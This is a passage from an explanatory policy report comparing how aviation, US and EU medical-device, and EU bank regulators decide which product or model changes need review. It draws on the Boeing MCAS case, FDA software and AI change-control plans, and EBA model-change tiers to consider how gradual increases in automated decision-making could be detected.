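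The international reviewers similarly concluded that the changed product rule worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects or interactions between systems. The FAA and Boeing had followed the rule. The reviewers said MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". They thought FAA engineers would probably have opened an issue paper, a formal record of a certification question, had they known the details. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers on the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

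The mildest verdict came from the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a group of aviation experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary. *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called the certification system effective. Every expert the committee asked thought that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer design, but the committee wanted the FAA to consider the effect of multiple changes over time. Its findings are weaker evidence about Boeing's conduct than those of the other reports because it reviewed the certification process and did not investigate or assign fault.

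The FAA's own draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the regulations. House staff took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. The Inspector General and the international reviewers held a similar view of the regulations, though they judged Boeing less harshly.

Deliberate splitting fits this case least well of the earlier explanations for missed notifications, because Boeing raised the limit in one large step. The 2013 plan looks like a deliberate choice of a less demanding label. The failure to report the 2016 change may have had more to do with poor communication and with rules that didn't clearly require Boeing to hand over its revised analysis.

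### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted, in an agreement to defer prosecution, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The government also prosecuted Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

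The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement that avoided a trial. O'Connor criticised the new agreement but dismissed the charge that November at the government's request. The dismissal left neither Boeing nor any individual with a conviction over MCAS, and some of the victims' families challenged it.

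The case concerned what Boeing told the officials who set pilot training, so it did not settle whether Boeing had a duty to send its revised hazard assessment to the certification engineers.

### What the 2020 Act requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105 requires makers of large passenger and cargo aircraft to give the FAA specified safety information, even when the agency has delegated the certification work to the company.

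| Duty under the Act | What happened with MCAS |
|---|---|
| Describe any system that operates a critical flight control, or changes flight path or airspeed, without a command from the crew | Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system and gave few details at first |
| Report later changes that would materially alter the information submitted | Boeing did not update key certification documents after the 2016 redesign |
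| Report any failure or operating condition expected to have hazardous or catastrophic results | Boeing kept its finding about slow pilot reactions in internal documents |
| Describe such systems, and how to respond if they fail, in the pilots' manuals | The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out |

The first duty depends on something close to autonomy. It applies because the system acts without a command from the crew, regardless of the size of the movement. It requires disclosure but does not put the system into a particular change category.

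The Act also requires the FAA to check at several points during certification whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. The agency must normally review assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates safety findings on a critical design feature. For MCAS, those would have included the assumed four-second reaction time.

The FAA has put the reforms into effect gradually. As part of the response to the crashes, it issued a policy in late 2023 on which changes count as major and revised its safety assessment requirements in 2024. Another 2024 rule, which the Act called for, requires manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling risks.

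The FAA has taken longer to reform the changed product rule. It accepted all 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation Inspector General's 2021 audit but warned that many would take almost five years, partly because it wanted to coordinate with foreign authorities. In mid-2026 the Inspector General's office still listed two as open. One was to update the changed product rule, and the other was to set firmer procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, including formal records of its approvals.

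### Would the Act have caught the 2016 change?

The disclosure requirement would very probably have brought the change to the FAA engineers' attention, if Boeing had complied. MCAS moved a flight control without a command from the crew, so Boeing would have had to describe it in full. Boeing could hardly have argued that a fourfold increase in movement and a new low-speed role did not materially alter that description. It would also have had to disclose the finding that a slow crew reaction could be catastrophic, even if it had considered such a reaction unlikely.

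The manufacturer is still the first to judge what is material, and in 2016 Boeing's engineers regarded several MCAS problems as small, either sincerely or because it suited them. The Act allows civil penalties for knowing violations, which gives companies a reason to report doubtful cases. But an engineer who thinks a change is trivial may not report it.

Information can also reach the FAA but not the right person there, as in 2016, when some staff knew about the more powerful MCAS. The Act makes this less likely by requiring the safety assessment itself, which certification engineers are much more likely to read than a flight-test briefing. The recommendation on record-keeping in the pilot training group remains open, which suggests that communication inside the agency still needs to improve.

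The Act's reporting requirement would be harder to apply to a slower increase. Suppose Boeing had raised the limit from 0.6 to 0.9 degrees, then to 1.3, and so on up to 2.5, with a few months between steps. Each change might seem immaterial compared with the previous limit. The Act refers to changes that would alter "any submission", so the FAA could insist on a comparison with the original 0.6 degrees, but the Act does not explicitly require adding the steps together.

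## When must a medical device maker tell the regulator about a software change?

In the United States, a medical device maker needs the FDA's agreement before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change meets that test. If it concludes that a software update doesn't, it usually records its reasons and releases the update without telling the agency.

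The FDA addresses the cumulative effect of small changes more directly than the aviation rules do. A maker should compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, however many versions it has shipped since. The rules have no category for autonomy, but they cover changes to a device's safeguards, which can include a person who checks its output.

### The legal test

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Although it is called a notification, this is a form of prior approval, because the maker may not sell the device until the FDA clears it.

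Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the maker of a device already on sale needs a new 510(k) before significantly changing the device's design, components, manufacturing method or intended use. Significant changes include any that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and any major change in its intended use.

The FDA explains how to apply this test to software in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The guidance isn't binding, though manufacturers must still follow the regulation. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. Beneficial effects count as well as harmful ones, so an update meant to greatly improve patients' results probably needs a new 510(k) too.

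The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, and stricter rules apply to changes in them. Under the rules summarised in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker must seek approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies. It must report lesser changes to the agency periodically, whereas the maker of a 510(k) device only has to document them in its own records.

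### The software flowchart

The FDA's flowchart takes the maker through these questions in order. A "yes" ends the process with the result shown.

| Question | Result if yes | FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record it | A patch closes a security hole |
| 2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared device? | Record it | A fix stops the software from cutting off part of a specimen's ID |
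| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't effectively control? | New 510(k) | A brain monitor calculates an extra diagnostic measure |
| 3b. Does it create, change or require a safeguard against significant harm? | New 510(k) | A surgical robot's instrument may move further before a fault stops it |
| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | An intensive-care monitor gets a modified algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms |

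If every answer is no, the maker considers a few harder cases, such as a complete rewrite of a core algorithm, and then normally records the change. The results are only what the FDA considers likely, because a device's details can change the answer.

"Significant harm" in questions 3a and 3b means an injury that needs professional medical treatment, a permanent impairment or death. The maker rates the harm as if there were no safeguards. Software faults are systematic, so traditional statistical methods can't predict how often they will occur. If the maker can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk on severity alone, which makes it harder to dismiss a dangerous software failure as too unlikely to matter.

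Two of the FDA's examples for question 4 involve updates that make a laboratory analyser process samples faster. One raises throughput by 20 per cent and needs a new 510(k), while the other raises it by 5 per cent and only has to be documented in the maker's files. The FDA bases the distinction on how each update saves time, not on the percentages. The first shortens a chemical reaction, which could make the results less accurate, while the second moves samples to the right place sooner.

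The surgical robot in the table stops if its position sensors disagree by too much, and its maker wants fewer false stops. Widening the permitted movement beyond the cleared limit needs a new 510(k), even though the maker's own analysis finds the wider limit safe, but calculating the movement more accurately within the original limit does not need one under question 3b. The cleared limit is therefore a numerical threshold that the maker cannot change on its own.

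The example closest to a gain in autonomy involves an analyser that receives specimen IDs with invalid characters. At first, an operator has to check results for invalid IDs. The maker then automates the check, so that the software withholds any result with an invalid ID, warns the operator and logs the event. The manual check was adequate and the automated one is meant to be an improvement, but the FDA still expects a new 510(k). If the automated check fails, a patient's results could be lost or replaced by incorrect ones, which could lead to the wrong treatment.

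Replacing a human check with software can therefore be enough to require clearance. The example doesn't cover every such replacement, because question 3b applies only if the check guards against significant harm.

Question 2 could allow a maker to add some automation without a new submission. It covers changes that bring software into line with the cleared specification, which may include features that the maker described but hadn't yet built. The FDA wants careful analysis before a maker adds such a feature. The aviation committee's proposed exception for automatic landing raises the same issue of whether the original review examined the function in use.

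### Changes that stay in the maker's files

The maker answers the flowchart's questions itself, though the FDA encourages makers to consult it about doubtful cases. If the maker concludes that a change doesn't need a new 510(k), it keeps a written record of its analysis, which an FDA investigator can ask to see. Since February 2026, most of the record-keeping requirements have come from an international quality standard, ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier rules.

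If a software change, such as a new automated function, could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must submit it even if it passes every test. If the maker decides not to file and routine tests then produce an unexpected result, it should go through the flowchart again, because it may have to file after all.

### Comparison with the last cleared version

Suppose the FDA clears a patient monitor that sounds an alarm within 5 seconds. To reduce false alarms, the maker releases four updates that each add half a second to the delay. The fourth update adds only half a second to the previous version's delay, but the alarm can now take up to 7 seconds, 40 per cent longer than in the version the FDA cleared.

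The FDA tells makers to compare each changed version with a baseline, normally the device described in the most recently cleared 510(k). If there is none, the baseline is the version that the FDA authorised through its De Novo process, for new types of device without a predicate, or one that was on sale before 28 May 1976. A maker may change the device any number of times without a new 510(k), but should submit one "when the cumulative effect of individual changes triggers the regulatory threshold".

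When a device maker changes several things at once, it should assess each change separately and then all of them together. It must also consider the combined effects of software and hardware changes.

This comparison applies to every change, including those in a series where no single step would need clearance, whereas the FAA's method may never apply to a series of minor changes. Under a similar rule, the retailer with the refund agent would have had to compare each month's version with the original.

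The maker still does this comparison in private. If it wrongly decides that the total remains below the threshold, the FDA may not find out until it inspects the file or something goes wrong.

### When the baseline resets

The baseline moves when the FDA clears a new 510(k) for the device. That submission should describe the changes that required it. It should also mention earlier changes that the maker recorded without submitting a 510(k), if they concern details that the first 510(k) would have included. For example, it should mention a reworded warning on the label, but not a different resistor or printer driver.

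The FDA can therefore see the accumulated changes before they become part of the new baseline. It may still miss an increase in autonomy if the maker's original submission included little about how work is divided between the device and its users. For example, a maker that never mentioned a nurse's confirmation step might not think to list its removal.

A reset could also hide drift that hasn't yet reached the threshold. If a maker has gradually reduced human checks and then gets clearance for an unrelated change, its next comparison will start from the version with fewer checks. Drift can build up across products as well, because the FDA may have cleared a predicate by comparing it with an even older device.

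### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their models, and submitting a 510(k) for each significant update would be slow. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the listed changes without another submission. Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025).

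The FDA issued its guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and published the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The two editions appear to differ little in substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August edition as having the same three-part plan, limit on intended use and six sets of examples as the earlier one.

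A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The maker also states how often updates will occur and whether they will be the same everywhere or vary by hospital or patient. The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker must set the pass criteria in advance and may not release an update that fails them for a reason the maker can't resolve. The last part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

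To address drift within a plan, the FDA also says tests should compare each updated device with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it with the last version can reveal a sudden fault, and comparing it with the original can reveal a slow decline.

By law, every change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally expects changes to stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. Suitable changes include making a model more accurate, letting it accept images from more types of camera, and tuning it for a particular group of patients. The FDA's list of suitable types isn't exhaustive, but none of those listed transfers a decision from a clinician to the software.

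These limits apply even if the software gains an ability by accident. In one example, a maker retrains a monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable and finds that the new model can also predict instability. The maker must file a new submission before adding prediction to the device's indications, because the plan didn't include that claim or a way to test it.

A plan can permit automatic updates, in which software modifies the AI model without a person reviewing each change. The FDA considers these plans case by case and suggests that makers limit what automatic updates may do. Automatic updating gives software more autonomy over changes to the model but not necessarily over patient treatment, since a tool that constantly retrains itself may only give advice. Software can also control a treatment without ever changing.

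Before using a plan, the maker has to check that the plan lists the change and that the agreed method was followed. If either condition is not met, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker will usually need a new submission. A device that departs from its plan can also be illegal to sell, and the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction.

Changing the plan itself generally needs a new submission too. The FDA treats an authorised plan as part of the device and expects most changes to the plan to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Without this rule, a maker could add a change to its own plan and then carry it out without new review. The agency says it will focus its review on whatever has changed most, and a shorter "special 510(k)" is sometimes enough.

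A maker that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before any planned changes. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. That submission should summarise the planned changes already made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

### A ventilator that applies its own settings

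One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider can then program into the machine. The device's plan allows the maker to retrain the model to make its recommendations more consistent for a particular group of patients. In one scenario, the maker retrains the model but has to use a different reference standard (the benchmark for a correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker must then file a new submission, even though the plan allowed the change itself.

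Now suppose the maker wants the software to apply the settings itself. The FDA doesn't discuss this change, so the following answers are inferences from its general rules.

The existing plan wouldn't cover a move from advising a clinician to controlling a ventilator, because it lists only better recommendations. That move would probably also be a major change in intended use, which requires a new 510(k) regardless of the flowchart.

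The flowchart leads to the same result. The change has nothing to do with cybersecurity and doesn't restore the cleared specification, so the answers to questions 1 and 2 are no. Question 3a is about new or altered risks. In the cleared version, a bad recommendation affects the patient only if someone enters it. The new version carries out recommendations directly, so no clinician is involved to catch a bad one, which could kill the patient. Unless the cleared device already has another effective safeguard, the answer is yes and the maker needs a new 510(k).

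The later questions would probably lead to the same answer. The maker would need new safeguards, such as firm limits on the settings (question 3b), and the software would be delivering treatment instead of giving advice (question 4). The FDA might find that the new version isn't substantially equivalent to any device on the market, and the maker would then need a different route to authorisation.

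A maker could also reach this point gradually. The updates in this table are invented, and the likely results are again inferences.

| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the cleared version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software fills in the settings and the clinician confirms each one | Probably just recorded | Probably just recorded, if the clinician still checks each setting |
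| 2. The clinician confirms all the settings at once | Probably just recorded | Arguable |
| 3. The settings take effect after a minute unless the clinician objects | Probably a new 510(k) | New 510(k) |
| 4. The settings take effect immediately, and the clinician can override them | Arguable | New 510(k) |

The choice of baseline matters most for the fourth update. It removes only a one-minute delay from the third update, and the maker may have data showing that clinicians hardly ever objected during that delay, but compared with the cleared version it removes the clinician's decision altogether.

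The result also depends on how the maker describes the clinician's role in its risk file. If the maker classes entering the settings as a safeguard, removing that step clearly raises question 3b. If it classes the step as routine data entry, an engineer could answer no to 3b in good faith. The FDA's specimen ID example supports the stricter reading, but the maker would have to recognise that its own change is similar.

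Clinicians might also start entering every recommendation without checking it, which would leave the maker with no change to classify.

### A skin tool for patients

The FDA discusses the removal of a clinician in its example of software that analyses images of skin lesions. A primary care provider uses the software to help with diagnosis. The plan lets the maker extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but adding a thermographic camera would need a new submission.

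The maker then proposes a version for patients. The software would analyse lesions as before and direct patients to a dermatologist based on its preliminary assessment of whether a lesion is malignant. The FDA says this would need a new submission because it introduces many risks that the plan didn't consider.

The core analysis hardly changes in this example, and the software still can't carry out any treatment. But a professional no longer interprets the result before the patient acts on it, so a falsely reassuring answer could lead someone to ignore a cancer. The ventilator software would bypass the clinician in applying a treatment, whereas the skin tool bypasses the clinician in interpreting a result. Both changes would need FDA review.

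Some devices in the guidance already act without waiting for a person. One automatically adjusts an ultrasound system's settings while a clinician images a shoulder. Its plan lets the maker improve how accurately the software detects abnormalities, which doesn't expand what the software may do on its own.

### How autonomous are surgical robots?

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), a systematic review, Lee, Baker and colleagues screened nearly 38,000 records in FDA databases and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They graded the robots on a scale from level 1, at which the robot assists a surgeon, to level 5, full autonomy. They placed 86 per cent at level 1 and only 6 per cent at level 3, which they call conditional autonomy. Most of the robots had reached the market through the 510(k) process.

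The scale is the researchers' own, and the FDA doesn't use it to classify changes. Their figures suggest that highly autonomous surgical robots were still rare in 2023, but don't show whether any maker had increased a robot's autonomy through updates recorded only in its own files.

### The European test

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies, which governments designate and supervise, assess most devices that need outside review. For the highest-risk devices, the Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. A maker planning such a change must tell the notified body, which decides whether the device needs a new assessment. For many other devices, the maker reports planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

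A separate test applies to older devices that makers may still sell under certificates from before the current regulation. A device loses this transitional status if its maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose. MDCG 2020-3, the EU guidance on this test, includes a flowchart for software. It classes a change as significant if, for example, a "closed loop" algorithm, which acts on its own output, replaces required user input.

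The EU trigger is a qualitative test for a gain in autonomy, and it fits the ventilator change almost exactly. The maker wouldn't have to decide whether the clinician had been a safeguard or how severe a failure might be. Under the US test, the maker reaches the same answer only after analysing the risks. But the EU trigger applies only to devices with older certificates, and a maker could argue that an update that keeps a confirmation button still requires user input.

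### What the FDA did in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives recommendations to health professionals. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 edition seemed to require developers to offer a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. The FDA has now extended its enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce some requirements. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes a wider relaxation of oversight for tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently.

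A clinician's ability to review the output can affect whether the FDA oversees a tool. If a later version acted without that review, the maker might need to make its first submission to the FDA. Until then, the maker would have no cleared version against which to measure drift.

FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper in August asking for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed framework with two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the general approach and notes that these devices range from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

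The first axis is close to a measure of autonomy. The ventilator software would score higher on this axis once it began applying its own settings, even if its recommendations were no more accurate. If the FDA adopted such a scale, it could require a new submission when a device moved up the independence axis. For now, the paper is a request for feedback and leaves the test in 807.81 unchanged.

Other regulators may soon adopt PCCPs too. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for authorities that want to introduce them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on PCCPs for all medical devices, not just those with AI. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI and surgical robots, according to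 Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

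## How do bank supervisors decide which model changes need approval?

A bank in the EU must report every change to the models it uses to calculate how much capital it needs for credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. If the change is material, the bank needs its supervisor's approval. Otherwise it must notify the supervisor, either two months before the change or afterwards. By contrast, a US medical device maker can record many software changes in its own files without reporting them.

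The EU sorts model changes into tiers by how much they would lower a bank's capital requirement and by whether they appear on a list. The list includes reliance on human judgement but not autonomy. US guidance has no such tiers, and the edition issued in April 2026 doesn't cover AI agents.

### Why the rules focus on reductions

Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses. The amount a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted exposure, which is the amount it has lent, adjusted for the risk of each loan. A €100,000 loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as €50,000.

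Regulators publish standard risk weights. With permission, a bank can instead calculate them from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. EU law calls this the Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approach. The permission covers a whole rating system, including its methods, processes, controls, data and IT, so a bank can change a rating system without altering the model's code.

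A bank that needs less capital can usually lend more profitably, so it benefits when a new model rates its borrowers as safer. The bank is also the first to classify its own model changes. This explains why the main numerical tests for these changes count only reductions in risk-weighted exposure.

### Three tiers

The tiers come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014). In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical standards for banks, proposed a revision. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the tiers and the thresholds below but shortens the list of changes that need approval regardless of size.

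| Tier | Reduction in risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | At least 1.5% for the whole banking group, or at least 15% for the loans the rating system covers | Get approval before making the change |
| Prior notice | At least 5% for the loans the rating system covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months ahead |
| Later notice | Anything smaller | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

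A change can also fall into one of the two higher tiers because its type is listed. When a change requires prior notice, the supervisor has two months to object by reclassifying it as material. If the supervisor does nothing, the bank may go ahead.

Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposure, of which €10 billion comes from small-business loans with their own rating system. If an update to that system lowers the €10 billion by €0.4 billion, or 4 per cent, the bank can notify the supervisor afterwards, unless the rules list that type of change for stricter treatment. A reduction of €0.8 billion, or 8 per cent, requires prior notice. A reduction of €1.6 billion requires approval because it is 16 per cent of the small-business total, even though it is less than 1 per cent of the group's total.

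The group-wide test matters more for large portfolios. Suppose a mortgage rating system accounted for €50 billion of the same group's exposure. A model change that cut this by €3 billion would need approval because the cut equals 1.5 per cent of the group's total, even though it is only 6 per cent of the mortgage total.

Using a rating system for additional loans counts as an "extension", which has its own test. The bank needs approval unless it can prove that the data behind the system are representative of the new loans. Even then, it needs approval if the new loans' risk-weighted exposure is at least 15 per cent of what the system already covers, or if the extension lowers the group's total risk-weighted exposure by at least 1.5 per cent. The EBA added the 15 per cent test because a system might perform poorly on unfamiliar loans, and that risk grows with the size of the extension. The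 same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that is given a new kind of task, even if its model stays the same.

These thresholds would be a poor way to detect added autonomy in an existing use. A bank doesn't have to calculate the effect of a change that has no direct quantitative impact. If it removed a human check that rarely altered a rating, the exposure figures would barely change, and only the list could put the removal in a higher tier.

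### Splitting, phasing and doubt

A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones. It must assess modifications of the same nature together, and do the same for different modifications that it makes to a rating system at the same time. For example, a bank might change how it accounts for money recovered from collateral, first for some types of collateral and later for others. If the method is the same, the EBA treats this as one change and applies the thresholds to the total effect.

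As an exception, the draft lets a bank split a change that takes more than a year to carry out, if phasing makes the work more effective and efficient. The bank must notify the supervisor of its plan. It can then test each part separately against the thresholds, so each part could stay below a threshold that the whole change would cross. The supervisor could still compare the full plan with what the bank later did.

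Some banks had asked for this flexibility, telling the EBA that an improvement to one model shouldn't have to wait until others were ready and that they couldn't always predict changes far in advance. Other banks wanted a fixed period in which they would have to group changes. The final draft sets no such period.

If a single change affects several rating systems, the bank must apply the thresholds to each system separately. The EBA considered adding the effects together but decided that separate tests would be simpler for banks. A change could therefore lower the group's total exposure by more than 1.5 per cent without needing approval, if its effect through each system stayed below the limits.

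A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the highest category that might apply. Such a rule would have been useful at Boeing, where engineers discussed several doubtful points about MCAS and mostly settled on the milder interpretation. But the rule only helps if the bank recognises that a case is doubtful.

In each notification, the bank must explain why it chose the category, and someone independent of the model's developers must review that explanation. For a grouped change, the bank must also state the numerical effect, if any, of each part. This lets the supervisor check the classification without reconstructing it.

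### Why the EBA wants fewer approvals

Banks told the EBA that supervisors sometimes took several years to approve a material change. In the meantime, a bank might have to keep using a model with a known defect because the correction needed approval. Reviewing banks' requests also left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, conducted 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025 (ECB, 2026). More than 90 per cent of them began because a bank had asked for a first approval or for approval of a material change, including changes to fix problems the ECB had already found.

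The EBA considered several ways to reduce the number of approvals. Technical corrections alone would have made little difference. Lower numerical thresholds with a shorter list would have required approval for many changes that didn't deserve further attention. Banks suggested treating a change as material only if it was on the list and also crossed a threshold. The EBA rejected this because a bank could then make a large cut in risk-weighted exposure without approval if the change wasn't on the list.

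The EBA also estimated that if supervisors had used the numerical thresholds alone, the number of material changes over the previous three years would have been about 70 per cent lower. It considered such a large drop unwarranted. The estimate implies that roughly seven in ten of those changes had needed approval only because of the type of change involved.

This is evidence of how much a purely numerical rule can leave out, but it doesn't show that supervisors would have missed 70 per cent of the dangerous changes. Many of the omitted changes may have been harmless, which is partly why the EBA wanted a shorter list. The EBA reviewed only a subset of model investigations from 2022 to 2024, when banks were still extensively repairing their models to meet newer standards. It warned that future changes would probably be less fundamental and that the new criteria were hard to apply to old cases.

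The EBA kept a list partly because a threshold measured on the day of a change can miss effects that appear later. A redesigned model may produce almost the same exposure figures as the old one while the economy is healthy, then behave very differently in a recession. Added autonomy could present a similar problem, because an agent that no longer needs approval to act may get the same results as before until it meets an unusual case.

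The EBA acknowledges that fewer approvals mean accepting more risk. In its press release, the EBA (2026) called the revision a "pragmatic recalibration" that would keep supervisors informed of what banks were doing. That description is reasonable because most changes leaving the approval tier would still need prior notice. The main drawback is that a busy supervisor could let the two months pass without examining a change it would previously have had to approve.

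### Is the revision in force?

The EBA sent its draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The Commission normally has three months to decide whether to endorse such a draft. In June, the EBA's web page *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* still listed the revision as "not yet applicable". The new rules would take effect 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, banks must follow the 2014 regulation as already amended.

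### When people have less say

The draft has no category for autonomy, but several of its listed changes affect how much a bank relies on people to make or check a rating. The table shows the usual tier for each of these changes. A change that would otherwise need only notice becomes material if it crosses the 1.5 or 15 per cent threshold.

| Change | Tier under the draft |
|---|---|
| The rating model's design changes in a way that fundamentally alters its reliance on human judgement | Approval |
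| The bank changes its rules on when staff may override a rating | Prior notice |
| The bank removes a test of how well its ratings predict defaults | Prior notice |
| The bank makes such a test stricter | Later notice |
| The bank edits its own policy for classifying changes | Later notice |

The EBA limits the human-judgement trigger to changes in how a model turns information about a borrower into a rating. It distinguishes simple linear models, simple non-linear models and more complex ones such as neural networks. A switch from one type to another needs approval, partly because people may find it harder to interpret the new model or challenge its assumptions. A bank that replaced a simple scoring formula with a neural network would therefore need approval even if its capital requirement stayed the same.

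The trigger probably wouldn't apply if the bank kept the formula but stopped asking a loan officer to approve each loan. The rating would stay the same, and only the lending decision would become automatic. If the officer's work also influenced the rating system, the bank might have to report a change in a key process afterwards; otherwise, the change could be outside these rules. The draft is about whether a bank measures its risk properly, so it has little reason to cover a lending decision that leaves the measurement unchanged.

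Overrides are closer to the human checks that an operator might remove from an AI agent. Staff override a model by replacing its rating, or an input to it, with their own judgement. The existing regulation requires approval for a change to the override method. The draft would require only prior notice unless the change crosses a numerical threshold.

Whether the change crosses a threshold depends on how staff had been overriding ratings. If they mostly made ratings more cautious, ending the overrides would lower risk-weighted exposure and could trigger the approval requirement. If they rarely intervened, or their corrections mostly balanced out, risk-weighted exposure would hardly change. The bank could then give two months' notice and remove a safeguard that mattered only in rare cases.

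A bank couldn't remove people from the rating process entirely, whatever category it gave the change, because EU capital rules separately require it to complement a statistical model with human judgement and oversight.

The EBA dropped one trigger that would have covered a gain in autonomy quite directly. A borrower can count as in default before missing many payments if there are signs that they are unlikely to pay. A person may assess such a sign, or software may reclassify the borrower automatically. The EBA's consultation draft listed a switch between these two processes among the changes needing approval. Several respondents wanted the item removed or clarified, and it isn't on the final list.

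Under the final draft, that switch would usually need prior notice as a change to the definition of default, but it would need approval if it significantly changed which borrowers counted as in default. Approval therefore depends on the effect on the results, rather than on whether software has taken over a person's task, as in the consultation version. An automatic process that reached the same conclusions as staff would have needed approval under the consultation version but not under the final draft.

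### Looser checks and a bank's own policy

Validation is how a bank tests whether its rating systems work. Banks complained that giving prior notice of stricter testing was costly and could discourage improvements. Under the draft, a bank must give two months' notice before it removes an important test or lowers the pass mark, but it can usually report stricter testing afterwards. It must also give notice before it changes the validation team's responsibilities or position in the organisation, because this could make the team less able to challenge the model's developers.

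The direction of a change matters more than its size here, since even a small relaxation requires prior notice and a much larger tightening doesn't. A rule for AI agents could likewise treat removing a human check differently from adding one, without having to put a number on autonomy.

Some changes aren't clearly stricter or more lenient, though. Banks told the EBA that a better test may be stricter on some models and more lenient on others, and that focusing on the most important risks may mean checking minor ones less. In response, the EBA limited prior notice to changes that "unequivocally" lead to a more lenient judgement. A mixed change could therefore go into the lowest tier, although the rule on doubtful cases seems to put it in a higher one.

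Another difficulty is that the draft lets banks set some of the limits in their own change policies. A bank decides how much a change must reorder its borrowers, or redistribute them among grades, before that alone makes the change material. It also decides what proportion of default classifications must change before a new definition of default needs approval. Respondents asked the EBA to set a common threshold for defaults. The EBA clarified how to calculate the proportion but declined to set a limit, because banks' models and portfolios vary too much.

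The existing regulation requires a bank to notify its supervisor before changing its policy on material changes, while the draft would require notice only afterwards. A bank could raise one of its own limits, classify subsequent changes under the new limit and tell the supervisor months later. The supervisor could still object, and the fixed 1.5 and 15 per cent thresholds would still apply. But for a change that barely affected capital, the bank would both set the limit and decide whether the change had reached it.

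### What else did banks want?

The EBA received 18 responses to its consultation, which ended in March 2025. Industry respondents generally wanted a change's effect on risk-weighted exposure to be the main test. They argued that many listed changes were routine maintenance and that approval delayed useful improvements. Some also wanted supervisors to be able to move a change out of the material category when its effects didn't justify a full review.

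The argument about delays was strong, and the EBA accepted much of it, but it refused to exempt changes that a supervisor had ordered or new regulations required. A bank can introduce a new fault while fixing an old one, so the reason for a change doesn't show that the change is safe. The retailer in the earlier refund example would have faced the same objection if it had used customer complaints to justify giving the agent access to payment details.

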